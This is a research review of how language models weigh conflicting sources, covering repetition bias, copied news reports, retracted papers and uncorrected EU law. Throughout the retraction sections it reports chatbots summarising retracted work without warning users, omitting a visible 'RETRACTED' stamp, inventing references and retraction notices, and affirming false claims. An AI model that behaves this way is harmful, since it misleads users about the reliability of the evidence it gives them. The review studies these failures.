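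The closest test of whether source labels help a model choose between competing answers concerns geography. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, pretrained models on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, naming first one country and then another in the prompt. They counted how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries.

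| Parameters | Pretrained without labels | Pretrained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Labels helped, slightly more so in the larger model, but increasing the model's size helped much more. Accuracy for a single country improved by 6.7 and 9.2 percentage points. Both answers to each question are true somewhere, so the models had to learn where each claim applies rather than which one has better support. The same method might work for dates, but Mukherjee and colleagues tested only places.

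At least one large released model has been pretrained with source labels, whereas *The SMeL Test* (2025) described the source-labelled models it reviewed as small proofs of concept. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the large model's technical report, describes labelling each text at the start with its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens the model also learned to predict the labels, and after that it only read them. This shows that the method is practical at scale. But the stated aim was more efficient learning, and faster learning doesn't show that a model gives more weight to better sources.

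Trained models do seem to have learned something about which real sources are reliable. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that when models that process both images and text rate the credibility of eight news outlets, their ratings correlate with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news media. The models made some clear errors, and the website's own ratings are contested. However, according to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), larger and newer models are better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources.

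## When sources in a prompt conflict, does credibility or repetition win?

Repetition often wins over credibility, at least in the small and medium-sized models that researchers have tested most. Some of the newest models give copied reports almost exactly the right weight, but only in a test where the prompt states which reports share a source.

The question matters most for chatbots that search the web. A search for peanut advice might put one current guideline and three copies of an old news story that contradicts it into the same prompt. This is a *knowledge conflict*, where two texts, or a text and the model's memory, give incompatible answers. Copies are common enough for this to happen often. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of these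 links were due to news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented all the people, places and products in their questions so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Each prompt contained two tables about the same thing, identical except for one value. There were 7,440 such pairs of tables. In one pair, Sarah Kim's date of birth was 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model had to pick one of the two answers.

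The sources were invented too. They were government offices such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", local newspapers, named individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. For each pair of tables, Schuster and colleagues calculated

source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | same tables without sources).

As an invented example, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 52% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government office and B from a social media user. Subtracting the 52% removes any preference for the answer itself, leaving a preference of 18 percentage points for the government source. Schuster and colleagues averaged over all the pairs and showed the tables in both orders, because many models tend to pick the first table or the second regardless of what it contains.

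All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information labelled as having none. When both tables had sources, the overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the circulation figures were relabelled as article IDs, so the models weren't just choosing the bigger number. Adding a third option, "Can't be answered", left the order the same for 11 models. Most models rarely chose that option, even though nothing in the tables settled the question.

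### Two users, or one user twice

Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side more support. In the starting position, one table came from a government office and a conflicting one from a single user. They changed this in three ways:

| Support for the users' answer | Tables | Users named | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
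| Two users named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to the users' answer when the prompt contained two tables from two users, which could be a reasonable response to a majority. The models also switched when the same user's table appeared twice, which adds no evidence, but stayed with the government when two users shared one table. With two users, adding a second table made a difference of about 28 points, while with two tables, adding a second user made a difference of about 4 points. So the models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. This is *repetition bias*, a shift towards a claim caused by repeating it, with no new evidence or source.

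The models may even have given the second user too little weight, although the prompt didn't indicate whether the two users had learned Sarah Kim's birthday separately.

Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources. The instruction ended, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias toward repeated claims, but only the largest Llama model returned to roughly its original ranking of sources.

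### Repeated words, separate records and different outlets

The repeated table was both repeated text and an extra table, so the effect might come from either. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, separated the two. They showed four small models four different 40-word passages from one document, either as a single record or as four, with the same wording each time and no repeated text. Splitting the passages into four records raised their influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four different sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The number of separate items in the prompt therefore matters even without repeated wording.

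The names on the items can matter too. Metales and colleagues asked models whether false claims about invented people were true, after showing them news reports that made the claims. These are the shares of false claims that the models accepted:

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
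| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 0% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three reports in different words, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 36% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since the reports were their only evidence. The mistake is therefore believing a report much more readily after seeing two copies of it, not believing it in the first place.

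Llama 3.2 was also one of the 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?*, where showing one user's table twice was enough to change its answer. In the test by Metales and colleagues, three copies from one outlet had no such effect on it, but three copies from three outlets did. The tasks differ, because that test included no rival version and asked only whether a claim was true, but the results show that the finding about repeated text doesn't hold for every kind of question. More copies didn't always raise acceptance. With ten copies from ten outlets, Llama's acceptance fell back to 44% and phi4's to 50%.

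Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the three models to use the note about the wire story. When a table replaced the note and listed the same original source for all three reports, it accepted just 1% of the claims. Without the note or the table, three rewordings persuaded it more than three exact copies did, so a little rewriting would be enough to mislead it.

### Training a model to ignore copies

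Since instructions weren't enough, Schuster and colleagues tried fine-tuning. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model. One copy, the *teacher*, stayed as it was. The other, the *student*, learned to answer prompts with a repeated table as the teacher answered the same prompts without the repetition. The training loss has two parts:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition).

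D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities and also appears in the pretraining loss. The first part keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes. Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a 60% probability without repetition, and repeating the user's table lowers this to 30%. The student starts identical to the teacher, so the first part is initially zero. The second part is 0.8 × (0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7)), or about 0.15, and training reduces it by moving the student's 30% back towards 60%.

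The student trained on newspapers and named individuals, followed by 200 more steps on the first part of the loss alone. Schuster and colleagues then tested it on government offices and social media users, which it hadn't met in this training. They also gave it an instruction to consider credibility, so these results come from the training and the instruction together:

| Percentage points | Original model | Trained model with instruction |
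|---|---|---|
| Shift from repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift from repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

Less than an hour of training on one graphics card reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences. However, the test covered a single small model that had to choose immediately between two answers, without reasoning, and the repeated claims were exact copies. The method also preserves the teacher's preferences, so a teacher that trusted the British government's 1998 peanut report over a parent describing the 2015 trial would pass that preference on to its student.

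Developers could instead remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real news articles and showed the models only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, and Llama 3.2's fell to 7%. But their copy detector compared wording, and it caught none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. They also checked whether a report named anyone or anything that an earlier one hadn't, which caught most such rewrites but only 17% of the derivative reports that occur naturally.

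### Fan fiction against the encyclopedia

*The SMeL Test* measures whether models can ignore a bad source when its claims are not repeated. Its documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each has a web address. The prompt includes an instruction to discard less trustworthy sources, along with irrelevant documents as distractions.

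There are three tasks. In one, only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document disagree about a number. In the last, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable document. The failure rates with fan fiction as the unreliable source, and Britannica as the reliable one where there was one, were:

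| Model | Fan fiction is the only source | Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Summary uses the fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The last three models reason before they answer, and they were much better than GPT-4o at resolving contradictions. Yet o3, which almost always followed Britannica over fan fiction, also repeated the fan fiction almost every time it was the only source. All the models could correctly identify the better sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the point that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction.

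Models had more trouble with real news. When a Reuters story conflicted with an article from an unreliable website, GPT-4o failed 28.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24.0% of the time, although most of Gemini's failures were refusals to choose. The two articles had a similar style, which probably made the difference in reliability less obvious. The test included no reliable but outdated documents, and the paper suggests that models would find outdated information even harder to discard.

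### Reasoning models and stated reliability

These models are more than a year old. The most exact evidence on newer ones comes from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026). Its prompts describe two sources that each give three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompts also give the prior probability of each answer and how far the reports from one source share their errors. This is enough to calculate the correct probability with Bayes' rule.

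Three reports that agree should count as three if they are independent, as one if they are in effect copies, and as 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both using a low level of reasoning, gave the reports a weight of 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model with reasoning turned off, gave them 2.64, and it counted three copies as 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, instead gave the reports too little weight.

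An instruction to count each source only once made Opus and Sol worse when the reports were independent, because it made them discard good evidence. So the same instruction can help one model and harm another. But all these prompts state how the reports depend on each other, which makes the task closer to a probability exercise than to reading the web. Opus and Sol can do the calculation, but these tests don't show whether they would notice that two news stories came from the same press release.

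*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested separately whether models recognise that two reports come from the same medical trial and whether they account for this when weighing the evidence. Models that recognised the shared trial could still count the second report as independent support.

Models can also misuse a plain statement of how reliable a source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen reasoning models multiple-choice questions and a predictor's suggested answer. Both moved towards the suggestion even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time, which should have made them rule that answer out. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was supposedly 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it was supposedly 90% reliable. GPT-5.4's rate changed little between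 those two reliability levels.

With real news outlets, the effect of reliability almost disappears. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which 13 models, including GPT-5, gave a number and were then told that a particular news site had given a different one. The size of a model's change in answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The models could rate the sites' reliability fairly well (a correlation of 0.41 with experts' ratings), but they made little use of this in their answers. The clear order of sources in *Whose Facts Win?* may therefore depend on big contrasts, such as between a civil registry and an anonymous user. Most disagreements about medical advice are between sources that are much more alike in appearance.

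### The illusory truth effect in people

People have a similar bias. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Students rated the statements that appeared in every session as more likely to be true than the new ones, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that knowing the right answer doesn't protect people from the effect. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) found that the effect can outweigh a source's credibility, as repetition did for the 13 models.

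It is less clear that models show the same effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four small models a series of social media feeds that kept repeating one statement, then asked for ratings from 1 to 7. Repetition raised Gemma-3-4B's truth ratings by 0.98 points, more than its ratings of importance, interest or sentiment, as the illusory truth effect predicts. Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings rose by 1.01, but its importance ratings rose by 1.18, so it seems to have rated familiar statements more highly in general. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose by only 0.10, and GPT-5-nano's didn't rise at all.

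The comparison is limited even for Gemma, because the students had two weeks to forget where they had seen a statement, while the models still had every earlier feed in the prompt.

### From prompts to pretraining

In a prompt, rival documents appear together, often with their sources. In pretraining they are usually far apart, so an ability to compare documents may not help a model there. Claude Opus 5.5 could discount copies perfectly in a prompt and still recall the most-copied version of a claim when it answers from memory. Conversely, a model that is easily swayed by a repeated table in a prompt might recall facts well because its developers removed most duplicates from the training text.

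Prompt experiments can show what a finished model has learned about sources in general. The 13 models had never encountered the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, so they must have favored it because of cues learned in training. They may have learned those cues in pretraining or when they were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Repetition bias might also come from pretraining. A phrase that has already appeared twice in a document is quite likely to appear again, so a model that predicts text well would learn to give it a higher probability. None of these experiments tests that explanation. A test would require giving a model with known training data the same conflicting documents, once in a prompt and once as training text.

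## Do retractions and official corrections reach models and their answers?

Retractions and official corrections often don't reach models or their answers. To help someone who asks a chatbot a question, a correction has to be in the model's training data or in the documents it finds by searching, and the model has to use it. Corrections get lost at each step. Retractions and official corrections are easier to trace than a gradual change like the one in peanut advice, because each has a date and a public notice.

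### How later papers cite retracted work

Scientists keep citing papers after journals retract them, and they rarely mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) collected 48,134 sentences and table cells from open-access biomedical articles, each citing a retracted paper. Of these, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, a cut-off that allows for the delay between submission and publication. Only 722 of the 13,252 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

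A model given these articles would be trained on about 17 later passages without a warning for each one with a warning. It would also be trained on 28,439 passages from before the year of the retraction. A model that predicts this text well will learn to mention such papers as if nothing were wrong with them.

Citations mention the retraction much more often when the paper is notorious. Hsiao and Schneider review an earlier study of Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet*, which linked the MMR vaccine to autism. *The Lancet* fully retracted the paper in 2010, and 360 of the 502 citations from 2011 to 2018 (72%) mentioned the retraction. But half of all retracted papers get no more than two citations after the year of their retraction, so few attract this kind of attention. Most tests of chatbots use famous retracted papers, which probably makes the chatbots look better than they would on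 ordinary ones.

A retracted finding can also spread without a citation. Another study in the same review traced one retracted paper through the articles that described its methods or results, and then through 161 articles that cited those articles. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A program that looked for citations of the retracted paper would miss these 23.

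### Retracted papers in training data

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked how many retractions and other official corrections had reached four public datasets used to train language models. Gracia wrote down the methods and predictions for each step beforehand, published the data, and listed every departure from the plan. But six of the checks on the methods failed, and for three steps the timestamp meant to prove that the plan came first is 5 to 22 minutes later than the first results. One AI model, Claude, did all the reading, classifying and judging. A law student reviewed some of the examples, but two other AI systems did the review that had been planned for a lawyer. Gracia is also a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study, and so has a commercial interest in finding that uncorrected errors are common.

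Gracia searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers in the open training dataset Dolma, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. Matching by title and year found 12,651 papers. The first accuracy check failed because only 25 of 30 matches were correct. Gracia kept the matching rule and checked 150 new matches, of which 145 were correct. That implies that peS2o contains about 12,200 of the retracted papers, or roughly one in three. In health and biology, the share was almost half. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction.

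The claims in these 12,200 papers are not necessarily false. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, list the main causes of retraction as plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and honest mistakes. They point out that only misconduct and mistakes suggest that the findings lack evidence. An ethical violation, for example, may justify retracting a study whose results are sound.

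Among the matched papers in peS2o, the notices gave these reasons, often more than one for the same paper:

| Reason in the retraction notice | Share of matched papers |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

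Plagiarism and duplicate publication therefore account for a minority of retractions, and most other reasons do cast doubt on the findings. A model needs the retraction notice to tell these cases apart, because the paper usually doesn't give the reason.

Developers could easily remove most of these papers. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, marked 392 of 397 retracted papers as retracted when Gracia looked them up. But removing the papers would leave the passages that cite them, and 212 of the 397 (53%) had been cited a year or more after their retraction. A model trained without the papers or their notices also could not warn a user who asked about one of them. Keeping each paper and adding its retraction notice could let a model give that warning, if models can learn from such notices.

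### Uncorrected laws and technical standards

The European Union corrects errors in its published acts with *corrigenda*, notices that specify which words to replace and with what. The original publication stays unchanged, but the EU's legal website also has consolidated versions that include the corrections.

Gracia searched EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law used for training, for passages that had been corrected in the French, Italian or English version of an act. The search could distinguish the original wording from the corrected wording for 2,082 corrections, about 70% of those whose act was in the dataset. The dataset still had the error in 1,989 of these cases (95.5%). The files Gracia checked contained no corrigenda. The first version of the search failed its check, with 24 of 30 cases right, and Gracia changed the search rule after seeing the failures. The new rule got all 30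 cases right on a fresh sample, but the 95.5% figure depends on that rule.

In a random sample of 100 errors, 54 were minor. The other 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Changes of scope are the most debatable group, and leaving them out reduces the 46 to 20. One of the serious errors is in the French text of a 2002 directive, which gave the minimum period for keeping certain records as one year instead of two.

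Copies of the errors were less common on the wider web. Gracia found 124 of 1,764 erroneous passages (7%) in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages. Nearly all of these copies were on sites that don't belong to the EU. The count is a minimum because the search covered no more than five pages for each correction.

The study also covered RFCs, the documents that define how the internet works, whose editors publish lists of verified errors. Of 2,321 such errors, 60 appeared in a sample of English web pages collected more than a month after somebody reported them. One gives the number 51 instead of 53 for an option that computers use when they join a network. The corrected text appeared in later pages for only two of the 60. These figures count from the date of the report, and a stricter rule that counts from the last update to the list of errors leaves only two errors.

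In these datasets, the superseded version of a passage is usually more frequent than the corrected one, and may be the only version present, even though it no longer has any standing. An official correction also leaves less room than a scientific dispute for argument about which version is better supported, so corrected laws are a good place to look for models that repeat the more frequent version over the better supported one.

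### What models answer about corrected passages

Gracia wrote 59 questions about the serious errors. The answer to each depends on whether one has read the erroneous or the corrected version. Five models, ranging from Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters, to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion, answered the questions without documents or search. Of the 295 answers, 57 gave the erroneous version and 70 the corrected one. Almost all the rest gave neither, and only one was a form of "I don't know."

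So when the models committed to a version, they chose the erroneous one 45% of the time. The uncertainty is large (31% to 60%) because there were few questions and the models tended to succeed or fail on the same ones. For example, all five answered that a safety test for plastics that touch food was optional, as in the original text, but the correction makes it mandatory. The models chose the erroneous version 53% of the time for errors of scope and 32% for other errors, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

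If these models had repeated the version in EurlexResources, they would have given the erroneous answer nearly every time. They gave it 45% of the time, which is closer to guessing. They may have read corrected versions elsewhere, or remembered neither version and picked the one that sounded more sensible. The test had no questions about passages that never needed correcting, so we don't know how often these models get ordinary details of EU law right.

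Gracia looked for a direct link between training data and errors by comparing a model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. Both are *masked* language models, which predict hidden words within a passage instead of the next word. Gracia predicted that the legal model would prefer the erroneous passage at least 5 percentage points more often. It preferred the error in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, and the difference was not significant. The study therefore shows that corrections are missing from these datasets and that models make mistakes about corrected passages, but it does not show that the missing corrections cause the mistakes.

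### Labelling the corrected version

In a simpler test, which produced the most useful result, Gracia showed the same five models both versions of each passage, in both orders, and asked which one was correct and applied.

| What the prompt contained | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the act | 53.4% |
| The passages, the name of the act, and a label with each version's date and status | 92.9% |

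Without labels, the four larger models chose the second passage 82% to 95% of the time, so they were mostly choosing by position. Naming the act made no difference, which suggests that they couldn't recall which wording was in force. With labels such as "corrigendum" and a date, these four models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, but Mistral 7B chose it only 65% of the time.

This was an easy test, as Gracia acknowledges. The prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum, and the labels showed which, so a model could do well by following the label without weighing the two versions. Still, the test shows that the larger models can use a correction when its status is next to the text and the question is about that status. They did this even when they had earlier given the wrong answer from memory. A label inside a training document might work quite differently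 from one in a prompt.

### Do models know about retractions?

A chatbot may rely on a retracted paper without warning the user for several reasons. The model may never have learned of the retraction, it may have learned of it but left it out of the answer, or it may have had access to a search engine and not used it to check. Better training data would help in the first case but would do little in the second. Most tests can't fully separate these failures.

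Thelwall (2026) tested models' knowledge of retractions most directly, in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* The test used 161 papers that had received a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave three open-weight models, running without web search, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12%).

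All three models recognised the same 14 papers, while only about 0.5 would be expected if their answers were unrelated, so these weren't lucky guesses. They also made only 28 false claims of retraction, compared with 48,803 correct statements, when given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. In many other cases they gave no usable answer. However, those were mostly ordinary articles, and models might make more false claims about sound papers that are as controversial as the retracted ones.

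The main weakness is the prompt, which told the models to answer "from its title and abstract". Many answers stated only that the text contained no sign of a retraction, so the models may have scanned the abstract without using anything they had learned about the paper. We can't tell how many of the missed retractions they had not learned about. A prompt that asked them to recall what they had learned might well have got better results.

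Even when the models were right about a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason, which made the information little help in judging the paper's claims. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma 3 gave fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility as the reasons. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed where its materials came from and how the researchers had made their measurements and processed their data. In other cases, a model invented a retraction notice for a sound article.

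Models can also confuse a paper's status with its author's reputation. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which ones had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who tops Retraction Watch's ranking by number of retractions. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted, and the other 32 were by other people called J. Boldt.

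On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. The chatbots had apparently learned something about Boldt and applied it to his work in general. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed, and the chatbots now called some papers merely worth checking.

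### Knowing but not saying

In the best-known test of chatbots on retracted papers, Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date, to rate the quality of 217 papers from their titles and abstracts. They ran the test in September 2024 and didn't ask the model about retraction. Most of the papers had been retracted, and the others had corrections or had raised serious concerns. The model rated each paper 30 times, using the official scale for assessing British university research. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or any relevant error, and 73% of the papers had an average score between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

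The test accidentally included two more papers with a retraction notice in place of an abstract. Their average scores were 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have marked them down because of the retractions, or just because the notices don't describe any research.

Thelwall and colleagues thought the model probably had information about the retractions, since the notices are on the public web, but suspected that it couldn't connect a notice with a paper's title and abstract. Thelwall's later results, though they come from different models, make it somewhat more plausible that the model lacked this information. The 2024 test can't show which explanation is right, because a model with information about a retraction might still leave it out of a report on quality unless asked about it.

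They also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the same model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. About two-thirds of the answers were positive, ranging from "true" to "partially true", and only 1% said the claim was false. At least one claim the model affirmed is certainly wrong. It said that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, but the only fossil of this species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model was consistently doubtful about only five claims, three of them about Covid-19. Its training text probably contained many corrections on these subjects, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful about them.

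But the two-thirds figure isn't an error rate, because some of the retracted claims may still be true. The study also didn't compare them with claims from sound papers, so we don't know whether the model was any less positive about the retracted ones.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. Each question gave a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. The results were:

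| Out of 93 answers | ChatGPT-4o | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a retracted paper | 74 | 69 | 1 |
| Mentioned the retraction | 46 | 32 | 0 |
| Contained an invented reference | 5 | 15 | 82 |

The study's text doesn't always match its table. The text gives 47 warnings for ChatGPT, and in one place it gives 53 retracted papers for Grok, although its other figures are consistent with the table's 69.

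The question asked for the retracted study, so a chatbot was right to name it but should also have warned that it was retracted. ChatGPT gave no warning in more than a third of the cases where it named the retracted paper, and Grok gave none in more than half. When ChatGPT gave a warning, it also explained the reason for the retraction and advised caution. None of the chatbots called any of 20 other papers retracted. DeepSeek named only one retracted paper, but it rarely found the right study and usually made one up, so the low count isn't evidence that it was careful. Yao and colleagues didn't separate what the chatbots had learned in training from what they looked up, so a missing warning could have any of the causes above.

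Later papers sometimes make this result sound worse than it is. Chauhan (2026) writes in *Dead Science Walking* that the three chatbots used 84 of the 93 retracted papers in their answers. That figure matches the number of papers that ChatGPT, Grok or both used, and many of those answers included a clear warning.

A librarian's tests provide the clearest cases of systems receiving notice of a retraction and not using it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay uploaded the PDF of a retracted paper with "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across the page. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM all summarised it without a warning. According to Tay, systems often miss such a stamp unless the user asks whether the paper has been retracted, which suggests that the stamp is in the model's input even when the summary omits it.

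The models in Thelwall's test did much better when the word "retracted" appeared in plain text. Three of the supposedly sound articles had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and the models correctly called them retracted in eight out of nine cases when they had the full text. The question was about the document's status, as in Gracia's test with labels. A request for a summary isn't about status, and the models seem to have treated the stamp as irrelevant. Similarly, o3 repeated fan fiction when nothing else in the prompt contradicted it.

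### Do chatbots with web search check?

Searching should solve much of this problem, because a retraction notice is usually easy to find. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools (six general chatbots and three research tools) between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and five papers retracted very recently.

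The researchers asked each tool five questions about each paper. The first two used the paper's keywords to ask for an overview of the subject and for relevant articles. The others asked for a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. A tool passed only if all five answers were correct. In its first three answers, it had to leave the paper out or mention the retraction, and words like "controversial" didn't count as mentioning it.

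| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in an overview without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The research tools did worst, although their users have the most reason to care about retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools search their own databases, which may not keep up with retractions. They separately assessed OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, and reported in the first submitted version of their paper that it was fully correct for only 2 of 13 papers.

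With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. The tools also sometimes contradicted themselves. When Consensus was asked each question twice, its two answers differed in correctness for a quarter of the questions. The overview figures are probably too high for some tools, because a tool that never found the retracted paper was counted as correct. The pass mark was also strict, so a chatbot that handled four questions well but left out one warning scored the same as one that got everything wrong.

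One research tool cited far fewer retracted papers after it added retraction data. In June 2025, journalists asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch's database and other sources, and in August it cited only five of the same papers. This was one informal test without a control group, but the drop is large, and the simplest explanation is that the tool lacked the information before.

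Tay found that a tool's source of information about retractions matters too. He compared a famous retracted paper, about mentoring in science, with one from the same year whose retraction drew little comment. Ai2 ScholarQA mentioned the famous retraction but missed the quiet one, probably because it had relied on other articles that discussed the first paper. Undermind, another research tool, caught only the quiet retraction. Its record of that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, while its record of the famous one didn't. The general web research modes from OpenAI and Google caught both, and for the quiet paper they found a post on Retraction Watch.

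Tay reports that scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant could retrieve a paper that their own databases marked as retracted and then summarise it without mentioning the retraction. He recommends that these tools leave out retracted papers by default, as Scopus AI seems to do. For users who want them included, he suggests using ordinary software, rather than the model, to add the word "retracted" to each citation.

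Nobody seems to have repeated the larger tests on the chatbots of late 2026, which are much better at searching, so the error rates above are probably too high for them. But when McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT in October 2026 whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant and described it as peer-reviewed. It didn't mention that the journal had retracted the paper in April 2017. This shows that a chatbot can miss an old retraction of a well-known researcher's paper even when the user asks for trustworthy research, but we can't estimate how often this happens from a single example chosen by critics of retracted research.

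Checking every paper against a database would prevent many of these mistakes, but not all. Retraction Watch's database isn't comprehensive because people have to compile it by hand, co-founder Ivan Oransky told MIT Technology Review. Publishers also mark retractions in different ways. The databases cover only papers that a journal has formally withdrawn or flagged. Most superseded claims come from documents that nobody retracted, such as the 1998 report on peanuts, so even a complete database wouldn't catch them.

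## Do models keep up when the scientific consensus changes?

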